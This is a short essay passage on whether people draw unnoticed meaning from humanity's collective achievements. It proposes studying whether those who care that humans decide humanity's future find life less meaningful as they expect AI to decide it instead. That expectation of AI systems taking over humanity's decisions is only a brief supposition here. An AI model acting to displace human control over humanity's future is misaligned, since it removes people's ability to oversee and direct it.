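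The most important part of Mishra's claim remains untested. Every participant in this research, including the retired Germans and the children of Marienthal, lived when humans still ran their own affairs. They may have drawn some meaning from humanity's achievements without noticing, like the baker in Ohio who could say that "we" had landed on the Moon, and a questionnaire about "my life" wouldn't detect it. Psychologists could begin to look for this by asking people how much it matters to them that humans decide humanity's future, and checking whether those who care most find life less meaningful as they come to expect that AI will decide it instead.
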